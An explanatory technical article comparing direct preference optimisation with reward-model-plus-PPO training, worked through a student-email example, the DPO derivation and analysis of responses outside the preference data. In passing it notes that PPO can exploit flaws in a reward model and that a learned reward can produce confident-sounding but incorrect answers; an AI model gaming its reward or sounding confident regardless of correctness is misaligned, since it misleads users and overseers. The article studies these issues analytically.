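# Direct preference optimisation compared with reward-model-plus-PPO pipelines: what offline preference learning can and cannot recover

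## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. The resulting model can write fluently about almost anything but has no particular tendency to write what a user would want. Preference learning is one of the later steps that supply this tendency. People, or another model used in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they picked.

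Two methods dominate preference training. The older one, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate network on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will pick. It then uses reinforcement learning, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to push the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate network and no reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler, but it is harder to tell whether it produces the same language model as RLHF, mostly because that depends on what each method does where the comparisons give no guidance.

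### A prompt and two answers

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising, giving a reasonable explanation and promising a new date. Another suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. If a labeller picks the polite answer, the prompt and the two answers form a preference pair, in which the polite answer is the chosen response and the curt one is the rejected response.

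Developers normally train on preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers, often written by experts, and train the model to make those answers more probable. An SFT demonstration shows the model one good reply to the professor, and a preference pair adds a particular reply that is worse. Pairs are also cheaper to collect, because picking the better of two emails is easier than writing a good one.

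Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to a response $y$ given a prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or word fragments). Training should keep the policy close to the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the model after SFT. The two are typically identical when preference training starts.

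### From choices to scores

To turn picks into something a computer can optimise, both methods usually assume that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that people pick the response with the higher reward more often, though not always. The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

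Suppose the polite email has a reward 2.2 higher than the curt one. Then $\sigma(2.2) \approx 0.90$, so about nine labels in ten favour the polite email. Under the model, the remaining labels reflect ordinary variation in judgement rather than errors to correct. If the two rewards are equal, the probability of preferring either email is 50%.

The predicted choices depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the student's question would leave those predictions unchanged, so the zero point of the reward scale cannot be determined from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero.

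The model is much older than language models. Zeng and colleagues trace its underlying theory to research on how people distinguish perceptual stimuli and choose between means of urban transport. In one derivation, a person perceives each option's true reward plus a random disturbance. If the disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the logistic formula. This distribution is assumed more for convenience than because research found that people choose this way.

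### The two-stage pipeline

The first stage fits an explicit reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that gives any response a score. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the common construction: run a pre-trained language model over the prompt and the response, take its internal representation at the last position, and map that to a single number. Training minimises

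$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the preference pairs. A network that scores the polite email 2.2 above the curt one incurs a loss of about 0.11 on that pair. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 2.31. Confident errors therefore do most of the work in training. Once trained, the network scores responses one at a time, although it only ever learned from pairs.

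The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

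The pipeline runs as a loop. The program draws a prompt, samples a response from the current policy, scores it with the reward model, and subtracts the penalty from the score. If a polite email scores 3.0 and the policy now makes it 20 times as probable as the reference policy does, the log ratio is about 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 2.7. PPO uses this result to adjust the policy, and the next response comes from the adjusted policy. No human takes part in the loop and the prompts need no labels, so developers can use many more prompts than they could pay people to judge.

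PPO has to solve two problems to use the score. One is assigning credit to the parts of the response that contributed most to it, since the reward model gives a single number at the end of a response that may be hundreds of tokens long. So a second network, the value network, predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the prediction is 1.0 before the apology to the professor and 1.8 after it. In the simplest version of the calculation, the apology has an "advantage" of 0.8, and training makes it more likely. If the prediction had dropped, training would have made the apology less likely.

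The other problem is step size. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take several training steps on each batch of samples, but doing so naively often made destructively large changes to the policy. They therefore clipped the update. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability just before the update. With the usual setting of 0.2, it stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a helpful token had a probability of 10%, raising it past 12% brings no further benefit in that update. If the policy moves in the wrong direction, the full penalty still applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and training without any limit averaged −0.39.

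Those were robots, and Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that training signals for language models are not noisy enough to need such caution. They also note that the value network takes up memory. Xiao and Zhu count four models in the standard pipeline: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network. Some newer algorithms drop the value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for instance, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO and DPO as the standard methods that followed PPO.

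The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but only the KL penalty limits the total distance, because it compares the policy with a fixed reference policy. The clip compares the policy with a recent version of itself, which is updated as training proceeds, so a policy could take thousands of small clipped steps and end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

### What DPO takes in and gives out

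DPO takes preference pairs, a reference policy and a value for $\beta$, and produces a trained policy. It needs no reward model, no value network and, in its original form, no new responses during training. Its loss has the same logistic form as the reward-model loss above, but replaces the separate network's score with the implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start.

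*OffSeeker* (2026), a research-agent project that tried to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning, followed the offline recipe closely. After SFT, the model produced several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scored them on logic, factual correctness and overall quality. The developers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all, and trained with DPO using the frozen SFT model as the reference.

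In practice, the responses often come from a model other than the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets, and the model that wrote those responses may not be available to serve as the reference policy. In that case, they first trained a substitute on the chosen responses, to narrow the gap between the model that wrote the data and the model DPO starts from.

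### Explicit or implicit, online or offline

The standard two-stage pipeline differs from standard DPO in two ways. The pipeline uses an explicit reward model, while DPO uses an implicit reward. The pipeline also trains online, on new responses sampled from the policy as it changes, while DPO trains offline, on a fixed set. If DPO does worse, the cause could be the lack of an explicit reward model, the lack of new samples, or both.

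Online DPO separates the two differences. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current policy writes two responses at each step, another language model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues instead used an explicit reward model to score a batch of new responses, and took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They also treated "online" as a matter of degree, updating the copy of the model that writes the responses to match the model in training after every step, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. Never updating it is offline DPO, which performed worse than the other settings even though the loss and the source of the labels were the same.

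| Method | Responses during training | Source of the judgements | Reward inside the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | New, from the changing policy | Explicit reward model | Explicit |
| Offline DPO | Fixed set | Labels made beforehand | Implicit |
| Online DPO, Guo and colleagues | New, from the changing policy | Another language model | Implicit |
| Online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | New, from the changing policy | Explicit reward model | Implicit |

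*D2PO* (2024) points out that the two-stage pipeline is online in its responses but usually not in its preferences. People compared responses from an earlier policy, typically the SFT model, so the pipeline learns about later responses only through the reward model's extrapolation from those comparisons. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes offline and online, which describe whether the dataset stays fixed, from off-policy and on-policy, which describe whether the current model wrote the responses. A fixed set of emails that the SFT model wrote last month is offline throughout training, but it is on-policy only until training begins to change the model.

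### Where the distribution can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it encounters later. In preference learning, the responses, the prompts or the judges can change, and correcting for one change may not help with the others.

The policy's responses change during training, and it may start to write replies to the professor that are longer or more elaborate than any the labellers compared. Offline DPO never evaluates these replies. The two-stage pipeline does, but its reward model has to score text unlike the text it was trained on. Labelling new responses addresses this directly, which is why Zeng and colleagues suggest online DPO where the policy has drifted from its data.

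Users' prompts change after deployment. A student who first asked for help with an email may later ask about tax or a rash. Sampling new responses to the old prompts does not help, because the training prompts stay the same. Most experiments include a mild version of this shift. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues trained for instruction-following on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, then tested on the separate prompts of two public benchmarks.

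The judges can change too. The people who label the data may have different tastes from those who use the model, or a company may rewrite its guidelines for labellers. In the same experiments, a reward model judged the responses during training and two versions of GPT-4 judged the results, with the later version giving lower win rates overall. Even a fixed group of judges can have preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers, in which the first person ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore misspecified for the group, and which answer ranks highest will depend on whose labels are more numerous.

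### What it means to recover a policy

To recover a policy, as the word is used here, is to reach the policy that is best under the true reward and the KL penalty:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This is the pipeline's second-stage objective with the true reward $r^*$ in place of the fitted one. Rafailov and colleagues claim that their way of writing the reward permits "exact recovery of the optimal policy" under mild assumptions.

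How well a model reproduces the labels can be a misleading measure of what it has learned. If the true reward gap between the two emails is 2.2, even a model with exactly the right rewards predicts a new label on that pair correctly only 90% of the time, and a model that matches every label in a noisy training set has probably memorised some of the noise. Getting the order right is not enough either. A reward model that puts the gap at 0.2 ranks the emails the same way as one that puts it at 2.2, but it moves the policy much less towards the polite email, because the smaller gain in reward offsets less of the KL penalty. The label also gives no information about a third email, in which the student invents a death in the family. A policy can produce the polite and curt emails in exactly the right proportion to each other and still write the third one most of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues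 similarly note that no theoretical guarantee connects a fall in DPO's loss to a rise in expected reward.

The "true" reward in this definition is also only the reward that explains the judges' choices. If they tend to pick the answer that sounds more confident, $r^*$ is high for confident-sounding answers, and a method that recovers $\pi^*$ perfectly will produce a model that sounds confident whether or not its answers are correct.

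## How DPO removes the reward model

The two-stage pipeline finds its final policy by trial and error, sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy many thousands of times. The KL-penalised objective also has an exact solution, a formula for the best policy under any given reward, but nobody can compute it for a real language model because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. The sum then cancels out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, and the preference labels consist only of such comparisons.

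### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. With the prompt fixed, $\pi(y)$ can stand for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, and so is the expected reward, so the objective fits under a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

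Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

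In terms of $\pi_r$, the objective is

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_r$ are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the solution as the reference policy "tilted" by the exponentiated reward. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

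Suppose only three replies to the professor are possible: the polite one, the curt one and the one that invents a death in the family. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their rewards be 1, 0 and −1, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
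| Curt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| Invented death | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 1.733$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. This policy scores about 0.55 on the objective after the KL penalty, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. A policy that always writes the polite email scores only 0.31, because its reward of 1 is reduced by a penalty of 0.69.

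The optimal policy here depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes the polite email more than 99.99% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, it stays close to the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175.

### Solving for the reward

Real prompts have far more than three possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ replies of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating it is expensive even for someone who already has a fitted reward model. They therefore took logarithms of the formula and rearranged it:

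$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is still there, but it is now a separate term with the same value for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term disappears. For the true reward $r^*$ and its optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

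The entries in the table's last column are exactly 1 apart, like the true rewards, but each is too low by $\log Z$, which is 0.55 here. The log-ratios therefore recover the differences between rewards, where $\log Z$ cancels, but not the rewards themselves.

The equation gives people's choices in terms of two language models, with no reward in it. One of those models, $\pi^*$, is unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

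$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the DPO loss fits a reward model, as in the pipeline's first stage. The second stage is unnecessary because $\pi_\theta$ is already the best policy for the implicit reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) therefore calls the DPO policy a by-product of training a reward model.

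DPO computes the loss on each pair from four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the polite email a log-probability of −40 and the curt one −38, so the curt email starts out more likely. After some training, the policy gives them −35 and −43. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. Before training, the loss was 0.69 on every pair because the policy and the reference policy were identical, which made every implicit reward zero.

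The loss contains no separate KL penalty. The constraint enters implicitly, through the reference policy, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the policy has to change to express a given preference. For a reward gap of 2.2, the odds of the polite email against the curt one must rise about ninefold if $\beta$ is 1, and about 3.6 billion-fold if $\beta$ is 0.1. A higher $\beta$ therefore lets the policy fit the same labels while staying closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

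The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on. $Z(x)$ cancels from the probability of each choice, which gives a DPO loss for ranked lists.

### What a training step changes

Write $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is

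$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the second factor pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such losses contrastive because they depend on a comparison between examples rather than on each example alone.

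The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward puts the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the polite email's implicit reward becomes 2.2 higher than the curt email's, the weight falls to 0.10, and if it becomes 2.2 lower, the weight rises to 0.90. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate. Without it, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already very improbable, because log-probability has no lower limit.

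The weight also explains how noisy labels can produce the right gap. Suppose 100 people compare the two emails and 90 pick the polite one. Ninety labels push the gap up and ten push it down. When the gap reaches 2.2, each of the ninety has a weight of 0.10 and each of the ten has a weight of 0.90, so the two sides balance and the gap stops growing. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so no label pushes the other way, and a flexible enough model can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap. The explicit reward model's loss has the same property.

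DPO's gradient gives every token in a response the same weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a weakness in long chains of reasoning, because a single mistake leads DPO to penalise the whole response. PPO's value network can in principle locate the mistake. If both responses in a DPO pair open with the same sentences, however, the gradient terms for those sentences cancel exactly, and the update comes only from the tokens after the responses diverge. Pairs that are identical up to the mistake therefore give DPO a more precise signal than two independently written answers do.

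The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so a training step can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Rewards that give the same policy

DPO recovers the gaps between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, but not the level of those rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the level does not affect the optimal policy. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, as the earlier example of adding 100 to every answer's reward shows. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding 100 multiplies every term in the sum $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels when each term is divided by $Z(x)$.

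According to the DPO paper's main theorem, every reward has exactly one equivalent reward that is the implicit reward of some policy, namely the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. In the three-reply example, this reward assigns 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Any further shift would make the probabilities sum to more or less than 1. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be positive and the reference policy to give every response some probability, however small, which language models normally do. Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore still allows DPO to represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences.

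By the same argument, comparisons alone can determine a whole policy. With the rewards in the table, people would prefer the polite email to the curt one 73% of the time, the curt one to the invented death 73% of the time, and the polite one to the invented death 88% of the time. Those rates imply reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which fix the ratios between the policy's three probabilities. Since those probabilities must also sum to 1, only the optimal policy in the table fits.

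Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in DPO, as a kind of value for the prompt under the reference policy. In the example it is 0.55, the best score that any policy can earn. Subtracting it from the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but without a baseline of this kind PPO's updates can be very noisy. DPO's implicit reward needs no baseline. For PPO, some developers train a value network to supply one, though the network can itself be hard to train. Others subtract the reward of a human-written answer, in effect estimating the baseline from a single sample.

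*PILAF* (2025) restates the result in the other direction: any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Such optimality is not evidence of good training, since even the untrained policy has it. The untrained policy's implicit reward is zero everywhere, and with no reward to gain, the best choice is to stay at the reference policy. A policy that writes only insults is also optimal for a reward that favours insults. DPO succeeds only if its implicit reward is equivalent to the true one.

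### When the two methods reach the same policy

The theorem establishes what DPO can represent but doesn't determine which policy training will find. Four conditions must hold for DPO and the two-stage pipeline to both reach $\pi^*$.

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise no reward explains the choices, and neither method has a true $\pi^*$ to recover, although the two may still agree with each other.
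2. The policy network can express the optimal policy, and the reward network can express the true reward. Otherwise DPO settles on the closest implicit reward that it can express, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that which one is closest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair.
3. The dataset has enough comparisons over the responses that a trained policy might write. Otherwise many policies fit the labels equally well, and the two methods can end up with different ones.
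4. Both methods optimise fully. Otherwise each policy depends on where training stopped, even if both were heading for the same place.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both methods reach the optimum under these conditions, with infinite data in place of the third. They also note that the original DPO analysis treated the models as tables, with a separately adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. A table can express any policy, so the second condition held automatically, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for a single pair and states explicitly that the dataset must also record the true share of people who prefer each response, which one person's choice does not reveal.

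*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies, however few comparisons there are. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and that the network can express the best-fitting policies. The third condition still matters because, with few comparisons, the set of optimal policies can be very large, so DPO and PPO could reach different members of it and write quite different emails.

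The first condition is the hardest to defend. Swamy and colleagues consider the Bradley-Terry model unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, though they adopt it for most of their analysis. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, identifies two approximations in the pipeline: converting comparisons into individual scores, and relying on a reward model to generalise to responses outside the data. The review says DPO addresses the second but not the first. This gives DPO too much credit, because its implicit reward also has to generalise from the same pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) targets the first approximation. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the gap between log-ratios towards a fixed target.

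Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a fifth condition: the optimal policy must make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. They start from a useful consequence of the formula for $\pi^*$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy writes the curt email 20 times as often as the polite one. With a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of the polite email and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still writes the curt email about 2.2 times as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases DPO improves on the reference policy without making the response people prefer the more likely one.

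The observation is correct, but it applies to both methods, because the two-stage pipeline has the same optimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The substitution that produces DPO's loss is valid whichever email is more probable, and with enough labels, the loss is lowest at exactly this policy. The example shows that a KL penalty can preserve a bad tendency in the reference policy, and that a correct ordering of implicit rewards does not mean the model will usually write the better answer. Developers who want the model to usually write the better answer need a lower $\beta$ or a better reference policy.

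### A scorer inside the policy

DPO removes the reward model as a separate network, but *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that it leaves behind an implicit reward model, which can score any response to any prompt. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) adds that the quality of this score depends on how well the model generates text, because the score comes from a language model's probabilities.

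Scoring responses with the implicit reward also requires the reference policy. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that some released DPO models do not clearly document which reference policy their developers used. An evaluator can use the policy's probabilities alone, but performance clearly dropped when *RewardBench* tested this on ten DPO models, and *RM-Bench* (2024) also found a significant drop. Raw probabilities mix what the model learned from preferences with how likely each text was to begin with. In the earlier example, the curt email started with a log-probability of −38 and the polite one with −40. Dividing by the reference probability removes the effect of these starting values.

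Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO needs only two models in memory during training. But the scorer and the policy are no longer separate, which makes several routine jobs harder.

First, a developer with an explicit reward model can test it on held-out comparisons and fix problems, such as a preference for long emails, before any policy learns from it. The developer can run the same test on DPO's implicit reward, but only after training the policy, because the policy itself defines that reward. Correcting it therefore means retraining the language model.

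The reward is also harder to replace in DPO, for the same reason. With the pipeline, a company that rewrites its guidelines can swap in a new reward model without changing the reinforcement learning code. Changing $\beta$ is also simpler in the pipeline because the reward model does not depend on it, so only the reinforcement learning stage has to run again. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss that fits the labels, so a new value requires a new fit.

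Explicit scores are also easy to combine. A developer could add a politeness score to an accuracy score, subtract a penalty for length, and try different weights without collecting new labels. Standard DPO receives only the labeller's overall preference for each pair, so the labeller has already decided how much politeness matters relative to accuracy. Implicit rewards from several DPO models can also be added together, but each needs its own policy and reference policy to produce a score.

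Finally, a separate reward model can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, PPO trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, but DPO did not. They suggested that a DPO policy might use its implicit reward to label its own responses to such prompts. These labels would still come from the original comparisons and would add no human judgement about the new responses. An explicit reward model's scores have the same limitation.

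## Responses that nobody compared

A preference dataset usually contains two responses to each prompt, but the trained policy also assigns a probability to every other response. The DPO loss barely constrains those other probabilities. The two-stage pipeline constrains them more, but only if its reward model gives sensible scores to responses that nobody compared.

### The ratio inside a pair

Take the three replies to the professor again, and suppose the reference policy writes the polite one 40% of the time, the curt one 40% and the one that invents a death in the family 20%. The dataset has a single comparison, in which a labeller picked the polite email over the curt one, and $\beta = 1$. Training could produce either of these policies:

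| | Reference policy | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Curt | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Invented death | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| KL from the reference policy | 0 | 0.29 | 1.18 |

Both trained policies write the polite email nine times as often as the curt one. With the reference policy fixed, the DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so both policies have the same loss. Yet the second policy invents a death in nine replies out of ten. Dividing the first policy's polite and curt probabilities by eight and moving the freed probability to the invented death gives the second policy. The factor of eight cancels in the loss, just as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO.

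*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns, because the loss fixes how the chosen and rejected probabilities relate but lets both rise or both fall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if both fall, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. Gopalan and colleagues describe a weighting by number of comparisons, which gives errors about the invented death a weight of zero because nobody compared it with anything.

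More labels on the same pair would not help. If 100 people compared the polite and curt emails and 90 picked the polite one, both policies in the table would minimise the loss exactly.

### Whether PPO excludes the second policy

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO avoids some of the bad policies that DPO permits. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policies the two-stage pipeline can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

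The first half of the theorem follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If a reward model has the lowest possible loss, its optimal policy has an equivalent implicit reward, so that policy also minimises the DPO loss. If PPO can exploit a flaw in the reward model, DPO can therefore end up at the same flawed policy.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counter-example with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because a response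 with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Zeng and colleagues extend the example to any split between the first and third responses, and conclude that developers should not use DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly.

The strict separation depends on that zero, which the theorem behind DPO rules out and language models do not normally produce. If every response has some reference probability, a sufficiently wrong reward model leads PPO to the same policy as DPO. In the email example, suppose one reward model scores the curt email at 0, the polite one at 2.2 and the invented death at about 5.2, while another differs only in scoring the invented death at 1.6. Both fit the one comparison equally well, but full optimisation produces the second policy in the table when the invented death scores 5.2 and the first policy when it scores 1.6.

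*RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves the correspondence in general. If some reward function minimises the reward-model loss, its optimal policy minimises the DPO loss, and every policy that minimises the DPO loss corresponds to such a reward function. This agrees with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies. The result does not cover the counter-example, where no reward function minimises the loss because the single label lets the reward gap grow without limit.

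Even when every response has a positive reference probability, DPO can move nearly all the probability to responses outside the data. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, provided each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. They add that $\beta$ changes how fast training approaches such a policy, but not whether it does. A reward model with a separate parameter for every response would have just as much freedom. Fisch and colleagues argue for explicit reward models on the grounds that developers can regularise them more easily.

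### What limits the pipeline

PPO produces the second policy only if the reward model scores the invented death three points above an email that people are known to like. A more moderate reward model would score it between the curt and polite emails. The optimal policy would then give the invented death a probability between 5% and 31%, depending on its score.

PPO enforces this limit because it samples responses and applies the KL penalty to each one. Suppose the reward model scores the invented death at 1.1, halfway between the other two responses, and PPO has reached the second policy. Nine samples in ten are invented deaths, and each gets 1.1 minus a penalty of 1.5, or about −0.4. A polite email gets its score of 2.2 plus 1.5, because the policy now writes it less often than the reference policy did. The updates therefore move probability back to the polite email. The second policy scores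 0.01 on the objective, while the untrained reference policy scores 1.10. Offline DPO never samples an invented death, so it never applies this penalty to one.

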